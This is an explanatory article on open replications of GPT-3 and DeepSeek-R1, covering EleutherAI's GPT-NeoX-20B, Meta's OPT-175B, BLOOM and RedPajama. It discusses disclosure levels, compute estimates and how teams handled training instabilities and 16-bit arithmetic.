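# Open Replications of Frontier Language Models as Evidence on Rebuilding AI Systems

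## What is an open replication, and why treat it as a rebuilding experiment?

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large collection of text. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. The companies that build the strongest ones usually withhold some, and sometimes nearly all, of what another team would need to reproduce them. Since 2020, outside teams have tried to rebuild some of these models. In an open replication, a team other than the original makers tries to build a model that matches a named original, and publishes what it made.

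Most of the attempts try to replicate either GPT-3 or DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and let outsiders use it only through an online service. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 for anyone to download. This model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

Open replications offer some evidence on whether other people could rebuild a model if its makers were unavailable, for example because their company had collapsed, or if the makers had lost the AI systems that help them write code and run experiments. Nobody has tested this directly. A lab retraining its own model is poor evidence because it still employs the people who remember why the last run failed. Replicators have to work without those people, using whatever the makers put on record. Their situation only loosely matches these scenarios, since they worked in a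 healthy field where they could buy chips and ask colleagues for help, but they did try to rebuild a model and recorded what happened.

### What there is to rebuild

The AI stack is everything that goes into making and running a model, starting with data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) built GPT-3's dataset from 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cut this to 570 gigabytes by removing near-duplicates and most pages that a classifier scored as unlike a set of higher-quality reference texts. Then they added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to.

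A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The architecture is the network's design, including how many layers it has, how wide they are, and how information passes between positions in the text. All the models here are transformers, in which each position can use information from the positions before it.

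A model of GPT-3's size does not fit on one chip. Distributed training software therefore splits the model and the data across hundreds or thousands of GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic), synchronizes their work, and saves checkpoints so that a run can resume after a machine fails. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, produces a model that can continue text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

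*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical post-training sequence for a reasoning model. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Evaluation measures the resulting model on text or tasks that the builders kept out of the training data. The last stage is serving, in which software loads the finished model and uses it to answer requests.

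Most replications rebuilt the training side of this stack and borrowed much of the rest. EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3, assembled its own dataset and trained its own tokenizer. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, built their software on two public libraries for large-scale training, Nvidia's Megatron and Microsoft's DeepSpeed, and on a standard release of PyTorch, the common programming framework for neural networks. Meta's team borrowed more. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, used the GPT-2 tokenizer and existing datasets, and copied the network's starting values from an example script that Nvidia had published in Megatron for training a GPT-3 of 175 billion parameters.

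Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, trained on Summit, a US government supercomputer. Current versions of PyTorch did not support its IBM processors, so the team had to recompile PyTorch from source and assemble a custom training stack around it. Of these cases, this one comes closest to rebuilding the software foundations, though the team still worked from existing source code.

### Parameters, loss and the compute rule

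A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and a model's weights are the values of those numbers after training. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. In each training step, the network predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and software compares the predictions with the actual tokens and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens in batches of up to 3.2 million, which took roughly 100,000 steps.

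The number that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of *T* tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, given all the tokens before it. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. At one tenth the loss is 2.3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow: with enough data, doubling the parameters multiplies it by about 0.95. OpenAI published this four months before the GPT-3 paper. Anyone who set out to rebuild GPT-3 therefore knew in advance that size would pay, and roughly how much. The original makers had had to bet on it.

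Kaplan and colleagues also give the rule for how much arithmetic a run takes. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

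with *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, because they start from the unrounded count of 174.6 billion parameters. They leave out the attention operation (the part that compares positions in the text with one another), which they put at usually under 10% of the total.

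The parameter count can serve as a check on how much the GPT-3 paper discloses. Its table lists 96 layers with a width of 12,288. Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, 12 × layers × width², gives 173.9 billion parameters, and the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens and their positions into vectors, add another 0.6 billion. The sum is 174.6 billion, as reported. Embeddings are negligible at this size but make up a large share of the parameters in small models, and researchers disagree about whether to count them. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) illustrates the effect on the same training data, where the fitted exponent linking compute to loss varies between 0.065 and 0.074 depending only on the compute formula. The approximation is therefore more useful for sizing a big run than for fine comparisons between small ones.

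Converting operations to machine time requires knowing the speed of the chips. Nvidia rates its A100 GPU at 312 trillion operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Zhang and colleagues at Meta got up to 147 trillion from each GPU, a hardware utilization of 47%, and Black and colleagues got 117 trillion, or about 38%. At Meta's speed, GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ operations take about 595,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), or 25 days on the 992 GPUs that Meta used, if nothing ever stops. At the rated peak, they would take 280,000 GPU-hours. The difference depends heavily on engineering skill, which is one reason a dollar budget is a weaker guide to who can rebuild a model than it seems.

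All of this describes the final run, which produces the released model. It excludes preliminary work, meaning the tests and failed runs before the final run, and the compute rule doesn't predict how much of that work a team will need.

### Replication, distillation and similar models

People use "replication" loosely. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies on how GPT-3-like models spread, defines a replica strictly, as a model that starts from random parameters, has an architecture identical to the original's, and scores within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. This definition excludes failed attempts, which are at least as informative about rebuilding as successful ones. It seems better to call any attempt to match a named original a replication and to treat the closeness of the match as a finding.

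The looser usage also fits what teams did. Zhang and colleagues aimed to "roughly match the performance and sizes" of the GPT-3 models, and their settings "largely follow" the GPT-3 paper. But they used different training text, and they trained their largest model with a peak learning rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice OpenAI's, and batches of 2 million tokens instead of 3.2 million. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Nobody has made an exact copy of GPT-3, and nobody outside OpenAI could without the company's data.

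Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, differs from replication, although the resulting models can look much the same from outside. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek trained existing open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on the outputs of its own model, R1, using about 800,000 samples for the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. R1 had learned its reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, but the models trained on its outputs picked up the behavior without going through that process.

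Hugging Face's *Open R1*, the best-known attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's R1, set out three steps: recreate DeepSeek's distilled models by training on R1's outputs, recreate the reinforcement learning, and go through the whole multi-stage path from a pretrained model to a reasoning model. Only the second and third steps test whether people could make R1's abilities again if R1 were gone. The first step needs R1 or a large saved stock of its answers, such as the 350,000 worked solutions Hugging Face has published. Because the project's own recipes start from pretrained Qwen models, even a complete success would leave pretraining untested.

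Other teams built something of the same general kind without copying a particular model. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from the BigScience collaboration, is close to GPT-3 in size and design. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, considered replicating an existing architecture exactly but decided on a "middle ground", keeping to model families that others had already scaled up and testing changes to them. They also wanted a model that, unlike GPT-3, covered 46 human languages. BLOOM's design still drew on OpenAI's publications: the design tests in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) started from GPT-2's architecture and GPT-3's training settings. Rethink Priorities counts BLOOM as similar to GPT-3 and not as a replica. Models like this show which organizations could have carried out a replication. They are weaker evidence on whether the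 GPT-3 paper was a sufficient guide, since their builders were free to depart from it wherever it was vague.

OLMo, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also isn't a copy of any single closed model. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3, the 2025 generation, as a fully open model, including the weights, the training data, the code for every stage, the intermediate checkpoints and the logs. With these materials, another team could at least begin to replicate Olmo 3 in Rethink Priorities' strict sense, which it could not do for GPT-3.

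### How much the rebuilders had

In a natural experiment, events outside the researcher's control vary some condition from case to case, and the researcher compares the outcomes. Open replications can be treated as a natural experiment on how much documentation a rebuilding team needs, because OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Ai2 made different choices about what to publish. Those choices determined the disclosure level, which is how much information outsiders had to work with and the most useful difference to compare between the cases.

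At the lowest level, outsiders have only a model's outputs. These are enough to distill the model, if the owner allows it, and to compare scores, but they reveal little about how to build one. Black and colleagues tested their model against four versions of GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid interface and had to rely on estimates of those versions' sizes, because OpenAI had not confirmed them.

A paper adds an incomplete recipe for building the model. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues published the layer counts, widths, batch sizes and learning rates of eight models, the settings of the training algorithm, and each dataset's share of the training mix. They did not release the training text, and they described two of the five datasets, which together made up 16% of the mix, only as "two internet-based books corpora". Black and colleagues call the training data "almost certainly the biggest known unknown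 factor" in any comparison between their model and GPT-3.

Releasing the weights also gives rebuilders the finished model. They can read off the exact architecture, run any test on the original, and distill from it without asking permission. From the weights, they can learn only very indirectly about the data and the sequence of decisions that produced them. DeepSeek published R1's weights with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but kept back the training datasets and training code, as Hugging Face pointed out in *Open-R1*, the post that announced the reproduction project. The level of disclosure can also change over time. The January 2026 revision of DeepSeek's paper is fuller than the text that early rebuilders had.

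The RedPajama project shows how much a short description can leave out. It tried to recreate the training data of LLaMA, a family of open-weight models from Meta, using Meta's paper, which gives each of seven datasets about one paragraph. For the largest, Meta used five snapshots of Common Crawl and a quality filter, but didn't specify which snapshots or how the filter worked. Weber and colleagues chose five snapshots themselves, trained their own filter, and kept every page that scored at least 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had. Only Meta could check whether the contents matched too. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1 trillion of their corpus's 1.2 trillion tokens, it scored 4.1 points lower than Meta's on a standard set of benchmarks. Weber and colleagues suspect that the gap came from both the undocumented details of the data and the old chips in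 the Summit supercomputer, which forced them to use a less stable number format and a lower learning rate, but their run cannot separate the two effects.

Disclosure was never the only difference between the teams. Those with more published information to work from also worked in later years, with better chips and better public software. Olmo 3, Marin (from Stanford), Apertus and K2-V2 are at the top level of disclosure, with data, code and logs all public, but they are models that others could replicate, not replications themselves. The middle of the scale, where teams had a paper, or a paper and weights, therefore has the most evidence.

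| Case | Target | What its builders had from the target's makers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI, 2022) | GPT-3, as the aim of the wider project; the released model is smaller | The GPT-3 paper; GPT-3's outputs through a paid interface |
| OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) | GPT-3, in size and performance | The GPT-3 paper; the GPT-2 tokenizer; GPT-3's outputs through a paid interface |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | None; a similar model at GPT-3's size | No single target; the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers served as starting points |
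| RedPajama (Together AI and partners, 2023) | LLaMA's training data, tested by training models on it | The LLaMA paper, with about a paragraph per dataset; LLaMA's weights |
| OLMo (Ai2; Olmo 3 in 2025) | None; a fully open model that others can replicate | No single target; published research and public data |
| Open R1 (Hugging Face, 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models | The R1 paper; the weights, and so unlimited outputs; no training data or training code |
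| Other reproductions of R1's reinforcement learning (several groups, from 2025) | The reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 | The same as Open R1 |

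## How far did EleutherAI's volunteers get in rebuilding GPT-3?

EleutherAI's volunteers set out in July 2020 to build a public version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Nineteen months later they released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion. In that time they also produced a large public dataset, three smaller models and training software that they believed could handle GPT-3's full size, but they never trained a model that big. A lack of chips slowed them down more than the details missing from OpenAI's paper did.

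Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a server on the chat platform Discord, according to the group's own history. Leahy told VentureBeat that it began as "something of a joke". In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. Nobody paid them, and many had day jobs.

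### GPT-Neo and Google's TPUs

The group's first computing power came from Google, which lent researchers its AI chips, called TPUs, for free. Leahy already had access from an earlier attempt to replicate GPT-2. The volunteers had to program the chips in Google's TensorFlow framework, and for a model too big for one chip they also needed Mesh TensorFlow, a library that splits a network's arithmetic across many chips. In EleutherAI's *Onboarding*, an undated guide for newcomers that appears to be from 2020, the organizers called the library "very badly documented" and admitted to being "slightly out of our depth". They knew of about three public models built with it.

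The volunteers first trained models of GPT-2's size because they knew roughly what loss to expect, but the models did worse. A volunteer prepared the data again from scratch and got the same result, so the data and the tokenizer were probably not the cause. The group then checked whether the software was misreporting the loss. Their chips were also running less efficiently than Colin Raffel, a researcher who had worked with the library, thought they should. A network with a bug will often still learn, only somewhat worse, so faults like these are hard to notice without a reference point such as GPT-2.

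The organizers' early compute estimates were optimistic. They calculated that a trillion-parameter model would take 192 days to train on a pod of 2,048 TPU cores at its theoretical peak speed. By the same arithmetic, GPT-3 would take about 34 days. In early 2021, however, VentureBeat reported that the team no longer expected to be able to train a GPT-3-like model on its TPUs in under two years. Completing GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³ operations in two years requires a sustained speed of about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, under 5% of that pod's peak. Low efficiency and a smaller allocation of chips would both help explain the difference.

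The TPU code did yield two models, GPT-Neo 1.3B and 2.7B (the numbers are billions of parameters). In a look back at its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the volunteers considered them proofs of concept and left them in storage for months. They released both models on March 21, 2021, and were surprised that people cared.

### CoreWeave's GPUs, and GPT-J in the meantime

CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power, offered an alternative to the TPUs. The deal, which EleutherAI announced in the first days of 2021, involved no money. CoreWeave would supply the GPUs for a GPT-3-scale model, and in return the volunteers would thank the company prominently, publish the weights and distill the model into a smaller one that was cheaper to run. They told VentureBeat that they hoped to release a model similar to GPT-3 as early as August.

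To move to GPUs, the volunteers wrote new software, GPT-NeoX, on top of Megatron and DeepSpeed. In March 2021 Black wrote that the code was mostly stable and that the group was "pretty much just waiting on the hardware to scale up". By July the group had code that it said "could scale all the way to 175B, and beyond", but a global shortage of GPUs had delayed CoreWeave's cluster.

While they waited, the volunteers used their idle TPUs to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ben Wang wrote a new codebase for it in JAX, a newer Google framework that the volunteers found much less troublesome than Mesh TensorFlow. Wang reported that GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. This was the closest the group came to matching a GPT-3 model of similar size, but the full GPT-3 was 26 times as large as that version.

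### A substitute for GPT-3's training text

At first the volunteers planned to reconstruct much of GPT-3's unreleased training text. The *Onboarding* guide lists the same kinds of sources as the GPT-3 paper, plus others such as academic papers and chat logs. The organizers estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed about 400 gigabytes of compressed text.

The two book collections, which OpenAI had barely described, were the hardest part to rebuild. Even this early, the group had slightly more to work from than the paper. The organizers learned from a recorded talk about GPT-3 that both collections were mostly fiction, that the first was in English, and that the second held "pretty much anything". They planned to fill the second from Library Genesis, a pirate library, and wondered how to download that much "without inviting legal trouble". They also noted from the talk that OpenAI was deliberately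 vague about how it had split the training across chips.

A look at typical Common Crawl text, which EleutherAI described as an "abject horror", persuaded the volunteers to build something different. Ten of them curated the result, the Pile, and published it on New Year's Day 2021. It holds 825 GiB of text from 22 sources. Black and colleagues sort these into five groups:

- academic and professional writing, including medical papers, court opinions and patents
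- web pages, Wikipedia and questions and answers from Stack Exchange
- books
- dialogue, such as film subtitles, chat logs and the proceedings of the European Parliament
- a remainder with computer code from GitHub, mathematics problems and the emails of the bankrupt energy company Enron.

The Pile followed GPT-3's recipe in repeating the sources its makers considered better. It was otherwise a substitute for OpenAI's data, with much more code and technical writing than OpenAI had described using. A model trained on it could match GPT-3 overall but have different strengths. Black and colleagues suspected, for example, that the equations in the Pile explained why their models did better than others at arithmetic.

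EleutherAI's volunteers never tested the Pile on a model of GPT-3's size, but the Israeli startup AI21 Labs trained its Jurassic-1 model on it, as the model's developers confirmed to Black and colleagues. The largest version of Jurassic-1 has 178 billion parameters. Others were therefore able to build a model as big as GPT-3 even though GPT-3's dataset was undisclosed.

### Designing a model at a size GPT-3 never had

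GPT-NeoX-20B falls in size between the two largest models in the GPT-3 paper, which have 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. It has 44 layers with a width of 6,144. The scaling-law approximation gives 19.9 billion parameters for a model of that shape, the same number the team reports without embeddings.

At 20 billion parameters, EleutherAI found it impractical to try several learning rates and compare the results, as teams normally do. It instead interpolated between the learning rates of the next smaller and next larger GPT-3 models, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 0.6 × 10⁻⁴. To speed up training, it used roughly the batch size of the 175-billion-parameter model, about 3.15 million tokens. It chose the weight decay, which gently pulls parameters toward zero, based on smaller experiments. Because the data, tokenizer and architecture all differed from GPT-3's, Black and colleagues concede that the borrowed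 settings were almost certainly no longer optimal "and potentially never were".

Their paper shows how easily an error can get into a published training recipe. The text gives the learning rate as 0.97 × 10⁻⁵, which is far outside the range they interpolated. The configuration file they also published has 9.7 × 10⁻⁵. The figure in the text is the rate at the end of training, after it had fallen to a tenth of its peak. The error is easy to spot with the file, but a reader who had only the text might train a model at a tenth of the right learning rate and not know why it came out badly.

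The team also changed the design in several places where it could have followed GPT-3:

The team built a new tokenizer from the Pile, with a vocabulary the same size as GPT-2's. They used byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. The new tokenizer treats a word at the start of a text the same as one after a space. It also has single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so indented code takes fewer tokens.

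**Position encoding.** A transformer needs some way to tell where each token stands. GPT-3 learns a separate vector for every position and adds it to the token's vector. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary encoding, which acts on the two vectors that attention compares, a query *q* from the token at position *m* and a key *k* from the token at position *n*. It splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Rotating both vectors equally would leave their dot product unchanged, so only the difference in position affects the score:

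$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k) = q^{\top} R_{n-m}\,k$$

Here *R* is the rotation for a given position. The team rotated only the first quarter of the dimensions, which gave the best balance of quality and speed in its early experiments.

**Parallel layers.** Each layer of a transformer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. GPT-3 runs them one after the other, while GPT-NeoX-20B, like GPT-J, runs both on the same input and adds the results. When several chips share a layer, they have to combine their partial results after each part, so running the parts together halves the number of times they do this. In GPT-J's code, running the parts together had made training 15% faster, with similar loss early in training.

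In GPT-3, every other layer uses sparse attention, in which each position uses information from only some of the earlier positions. The team used dense attention in every layer because sparse attention would have complicated the code.

The parallel layers came with a mistake. Before each part, the network applies a layer normalization, which rescales the vector of numbers and then multiplies it by learned weights. Both parts should have shared one normalization, LN₁:

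$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x))$$

The code gave the feed-forward part a normalization of its own, LN₂:

$$x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)) + \mathrm{FF}(\mathrm{LN}_2(x))$$

By the time anyone noticed the error, the run was too far along to restart. Later tests on small models found no difference in performance, so the error was harmless. But it had not shown up in the loss curve, and a more damaging error of the same kind could have gone unnoticed just as long.

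Apart from the interpolated settings, the team made most of these departures by choice, not because the paper was unclear. The team also had knowledge that wasn't in the paper. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told Rethink Priorities that the group had already trained several smaller models and had spent a lot of time talking to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even so, she thought they "probably got a bit lucky" given how little testing they did. The project is therefore not a strict test of what people without that experience and those contacts could do with the GPT-3 paper alone.

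### The run itself

The cluster arrived in the autumn of 2021, with 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs in twelve servers. The first results were poor. EleutherAI recounts in its second retrospective that the volunteers were new to InfiniBand, the fast network that links the servers, and spent two weeks on trial and error and small speed tests before it worked to their satisfaction.

Black and colleagues arranged the model to keep the heaviest traffic within each server and off the InfiniBand network between servers. Each server's eight GPUs held one complete copy of the model. Each of the four pairs of GPUs held a quarter of the layers, and the two GPUs in a pair split the arithmetic of each layer. The twelve servers trained their copies on different parts of each batch and synchronized them over InfiniBand.

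The team started the run in about November, having forgotten to plan for storage. The volunteers wanted to keep every checkpoint for later research, but their configuration saved one every 500 steps, or 300 over the whole run, and these would not fit on the disk they had set aside. They did not want to disturb the run, so they agreed to move old checkpoints elsewhere by hand from time to time. "Of course, we forgot. More than once," EleutherAI admits, and the run crashed each time the disk filled up.

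Neither problem came from what OpenAI had withheld. Even with a complete GPT-3 recipe, the volunteers would have had to work out how to tune CoreWeave's network and how big a disk to buy. An experienced cluster team would probably have avoided the storage crashes, but someone has to learn such details for every new machine.

### Training past 300 billion tokens

The team originally planned to release the model at the end of 2021. But the loss curves looked odd to them, and the model was improving faster than they had expected. One pass through the Pile was about 300 billion tokens, about the same number GPT-3 trained on. Standard practice at the time was to stop after a single pass, since repeated text might lead a model to memorize instead of learn. The team continued training to see what would happen. The loss on held-out text kept falling, and benchmark scores kept rising.

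DeepMind explained why a few months later, in its work on the Chinchilla model. It found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of training text, and that models made the best use of a fixed compute budget with roughly 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than 2. GPT-NeoX-20B had 15 after its first pass, so more training was still worthwhile. EleutherAI says it ended up with the first "chinchilla-optimal" language model "completely by happenstance".

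The learning-rate schedule complicates this finding slightly. The published configuration lowers the learning rate gradually over 150,000 steps, and at 300 billion tokens the rate would still have been more than a third of its peak. Loss tends to fall as the learning rate comes down, so some of the later improvement probably came from the schedule. The configuration also raises some doubt that the second pass was unplanned, unless someone changed the schedule partway through. Black and colleagues saw no sign that repeating text did harm, but they acknowledged that other researchers had found that it did.

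The two accounts also differ on how many tokens the model was trained on. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, training ended in late January 2022, "after 400B tokens". According to the paper, the model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, which comes to about 472 billion.

The hardware figures provide a rough check on the token count. The team reports 1,830 hours of training at 117 trillion operations per second on each GPU, or 7.4 × 10²² operations in total. To save memory, its software ran every forward pass twice, which raised the computation from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. If the reported speed includes the repeated work, the model trained on about 460 billion tokens. This is close to the paper's figure of 472 billion, so the paper's figure is the better one, and the retrospective's was probably a loose recollection. Training on 472 billion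 tokens amounts to about one and a half passes through the Pile and nearly 24 tokens per parameter.

EleutherAI (2022) announced the model after what it described as a year of chip delays and debugging, and let anyone download the weights starting February 9. It was then the largest publicly available language model of its kind, but it scored below the full GPT-3 on most benchmarks.

### Why the group stopped at 20 billion parameters

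Rethink Priorities counts the project as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, because the model is much smaller than GPT-3 and performs significantly worse. That describes the result fairly, but it leaves open whether the volunteers were unable to go further or no longer wanted to.

Until February 2022 the main obstacle was hardware. GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 1,830 hours on 96 GPUs, and GPT-3's training took about 5.6 times as much computation. At the same efficiency, training GPT-3 on those GPUs would have taken about 10,200 hours, or 14 months without interruption. The cluster had also arrived months late. Meta had about ten times as many GPUs of the same generation for its own attempt.

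Black, the lead developer, told Rethink Priorities that a lack of compute had held the team back more than a lack of talent. The researcher there inferred, with 65% confidence, that the group could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 if it had had enough GPUs, but noted that people who haven't yet trained a model of that size tend to underestimate the difficulty. That caution seems right, because software that can hold a model of that size may still fail to keep training stable for months. The group had said since mid-2021 that its code could scale to 175 billion parameters, but it never got to train a model that large.

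The volunteers' own explanation has more to do with motivation. EleutherAI wrote in 2021 that building large models "was never our final ambition". They wanted researchers to be able to study such models, and at the time that meant training them. By the end of 2022 others had released models as large as GPT-3, and EleutherAI felt that "the torch had been passed". In the preface to its second retrospective, EleutherAI also wrote that interest in training and releasing large models had grown substantially since its founding.

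This explains why the group didn't go on to a bigger model later in 2022, but not why it had only reached 20 billion parameters by February, when nobody had yet released a model of GPT-3's size for download. Meta released one in May, and BLOOM followed in July. So the volunteers ran short of chips first, and by the time they might have got more, they had less reason to want them. They may also have run short of people. Phang and colleagues write that volunteers often drifted away from projects or delivered late, and several leading members left for paid jobs soon after the release.

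Chinchilla also made an exact copy of GPT-3 look like a poor use of computing power. Rethink Priorities used DeepMind's results to estimate that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, could match GPT-3's loss with a third of the arithmetic. EleutherAI's cluster could have trained such a model in under five months. But the volunteers would have needed about four times as much text as the Pile contained, and they would have needed DeepMind's findings in 2021, a year before DeepMind published them.

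## What went wrong when teams trained open models at GPT-3's full size?

Meta, BigScience, and a group from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu.AI had the GPUs that EleutherAI lacked for a model of GPT-3's size. Between November 2021 and July 2022, they trained OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B, respectively. All three teams ran into loss divergence, in which the prediction error rises sharply during training and may never come back down. OpenAI had published GPT-3's main training settings but not how it dealt with divergence. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares how the makers of large models kept training stable and lists GPT-3's method as "undisclosed".

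### What Meta took from OpenAI and Nvidia

Zhang and colleagues at Meta copied GPT-3's shape, including the 96 attention heads in each layer (parallel copies of the part that compares positions in the text). They also kept the main settings of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. They stayed close to OpenAI's settings partly "to reduce risk of training instabilities".

Following Nvidia's Megatron script, Meta drew the model's starting weights from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.006. For the output layers, the team divided the standard deviation by √(2*L*), where *L* is the number of layers (96), which gives about 0.0004. Megatron also supplied the code for splitting each layer's arithmetic across several GPUs. Meta combined that code with Fully Sharded Data Parallel, which has each GPU store only a slice of the model and fetch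 the other slices when needed.

Meta used twice OpenAI's peak learning rate but raised the rate to that peak gradually, over the first 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. For its smaller models, it raised the rate over 375 million tokens.

### Two interruptions a day

The run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, on machines in Microsoft's cloud, according to *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the model. Faulty hardware forced the engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times. Each time, they paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad machines, set those aside and resumed from the last checkpoint. They took more than 100 machines out of service. The cluster had 124 machines, assuming the usual eight GPUs in each, so Meta replaced almost as many machines as it was using at any one time. Because the manual restarts can't account for all the machines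 removed, Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also at least 70 automatic restarts. Together, the manual and automatic restarts would have interrupted training nearly twice a day.

According to the same technical notes, the cluster was running only an estimated 52% to 59% of the time. This estimate comes from dividing the total computation by the best speed Meta reported, so the true figure is higher if the average speed was lower.

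### How 16-bit arithmetic can wreck a run

Meta kept the optimizer's running averages in 32-bit numbers but the model's weights in FP16, a 16-bit format that takes half the memory. FP16 has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Its largest number is 65,504, so 256 × 256 is too big and becomes infinity. Its smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and anything much smaller becomes zero.

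Training can go wrong at both ends of this range. Activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer, can grow until they overflow. Gradients, which tell the optimizer how to change each parameter, are often so small that they vanish. Loss scaling protects the small ones. Before the backward pass, the software multiplies the loss *L* by a large number *S*. Every gradient is a derivative of the loss, so they all grow by the same factor:

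$$\frac{\partial (S L)}{\partial w} = S\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

A gradient of 10⁻⁸ would round to zero in FP16. With *S* at 65,536, it becomes 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, which FP16 can represent. The software then divides the gradient by *S* before updating the parameters.

Meta used a dynamic version, in which the software adjusts *S* during training. If any gradient overflows, the software skips that update and lowers *S*, typically by half. After a long stretch without overflows, it raises *S* again. Skipping an occasional update does no harm. But if the activations keep growing, gradients can overflow step after step, and 16 halvings are enough to take *S* from 65,536 to 1. Below 1, the scaling makes small gradients even smaller, so more of them round to zero and contribute nothing to the updates.

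Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in their run. When the loss diverged, the scaler tended to crash to zero and the final layer's activations tended to spike. This correlation doesn't show what started the process. Growing activations could have caused the collapse, but an excessively high learning rate could have made the activations grow.

A similar problem arises when GPUs average their gradients. With *N* GPUs, dividing the gradients by *N* before adding them up can make them too small for FP16, but if the division comes afterwards, the sum can overflow. To reduce both risks, Meta divided by √*N* before adding the gradients and again afterwards.

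### Which of Meta's fixes worked

The most useful remedy was to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. The team looked for a checkpoint where the scaler was still at least 1.0 and after which the activations shrank instead of growing without limit. As a result, OPT-175B's learning rate followed an irregular, unplanned path. Meta had started at twice OpenAI's rate, which may have caused some of the trouble, but it never ran the full model at OpenAI's rate to compare.

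Early in training, tighter gradient clipping also helped. Clipping limits how large a step the optimizer can take in response to an unusual batch. If *g* is the whole set of gradients, ‖*g*‖ its overall size and *c* the limit, the software replaces *g* with

$$g \times \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

The team cut *c* from 1.0 to 0.3, so a gradient of size 3 shrank to a tenth of its size instead of a third. Switching to a newer version of Megatron mid-run reduced the growth of the activations and sped up training.

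Other changes helped less. Resetting the loss scaler let the run recover from some divergences but not all. The team also tried plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in place of AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter. The loss soon stopped improving, and the team switched back.

Meta had already dropped some sources in the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, because they tended to make the gradients jump in tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The team kept eight of the 22 sources, including Wikipedia, patents, film subtitles and mathematics problems, and dropped the rest, including computer code, medical papers and court opinions. Zhang and colleagues do not specify which of these caused jumps and which they considered unsuitable for other reasons. It is possible to train a large model on the dropped text, since EleutherAI trained GPT-NeoX-20B on all 22 sources.

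### Why Meta published its logbook

Meta released its on-call engineers' 114-page logbook along with the model. Meta AI explained in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it wanted to make it easier for other researchers to build on its work and to show them how much human effort the run had taken.

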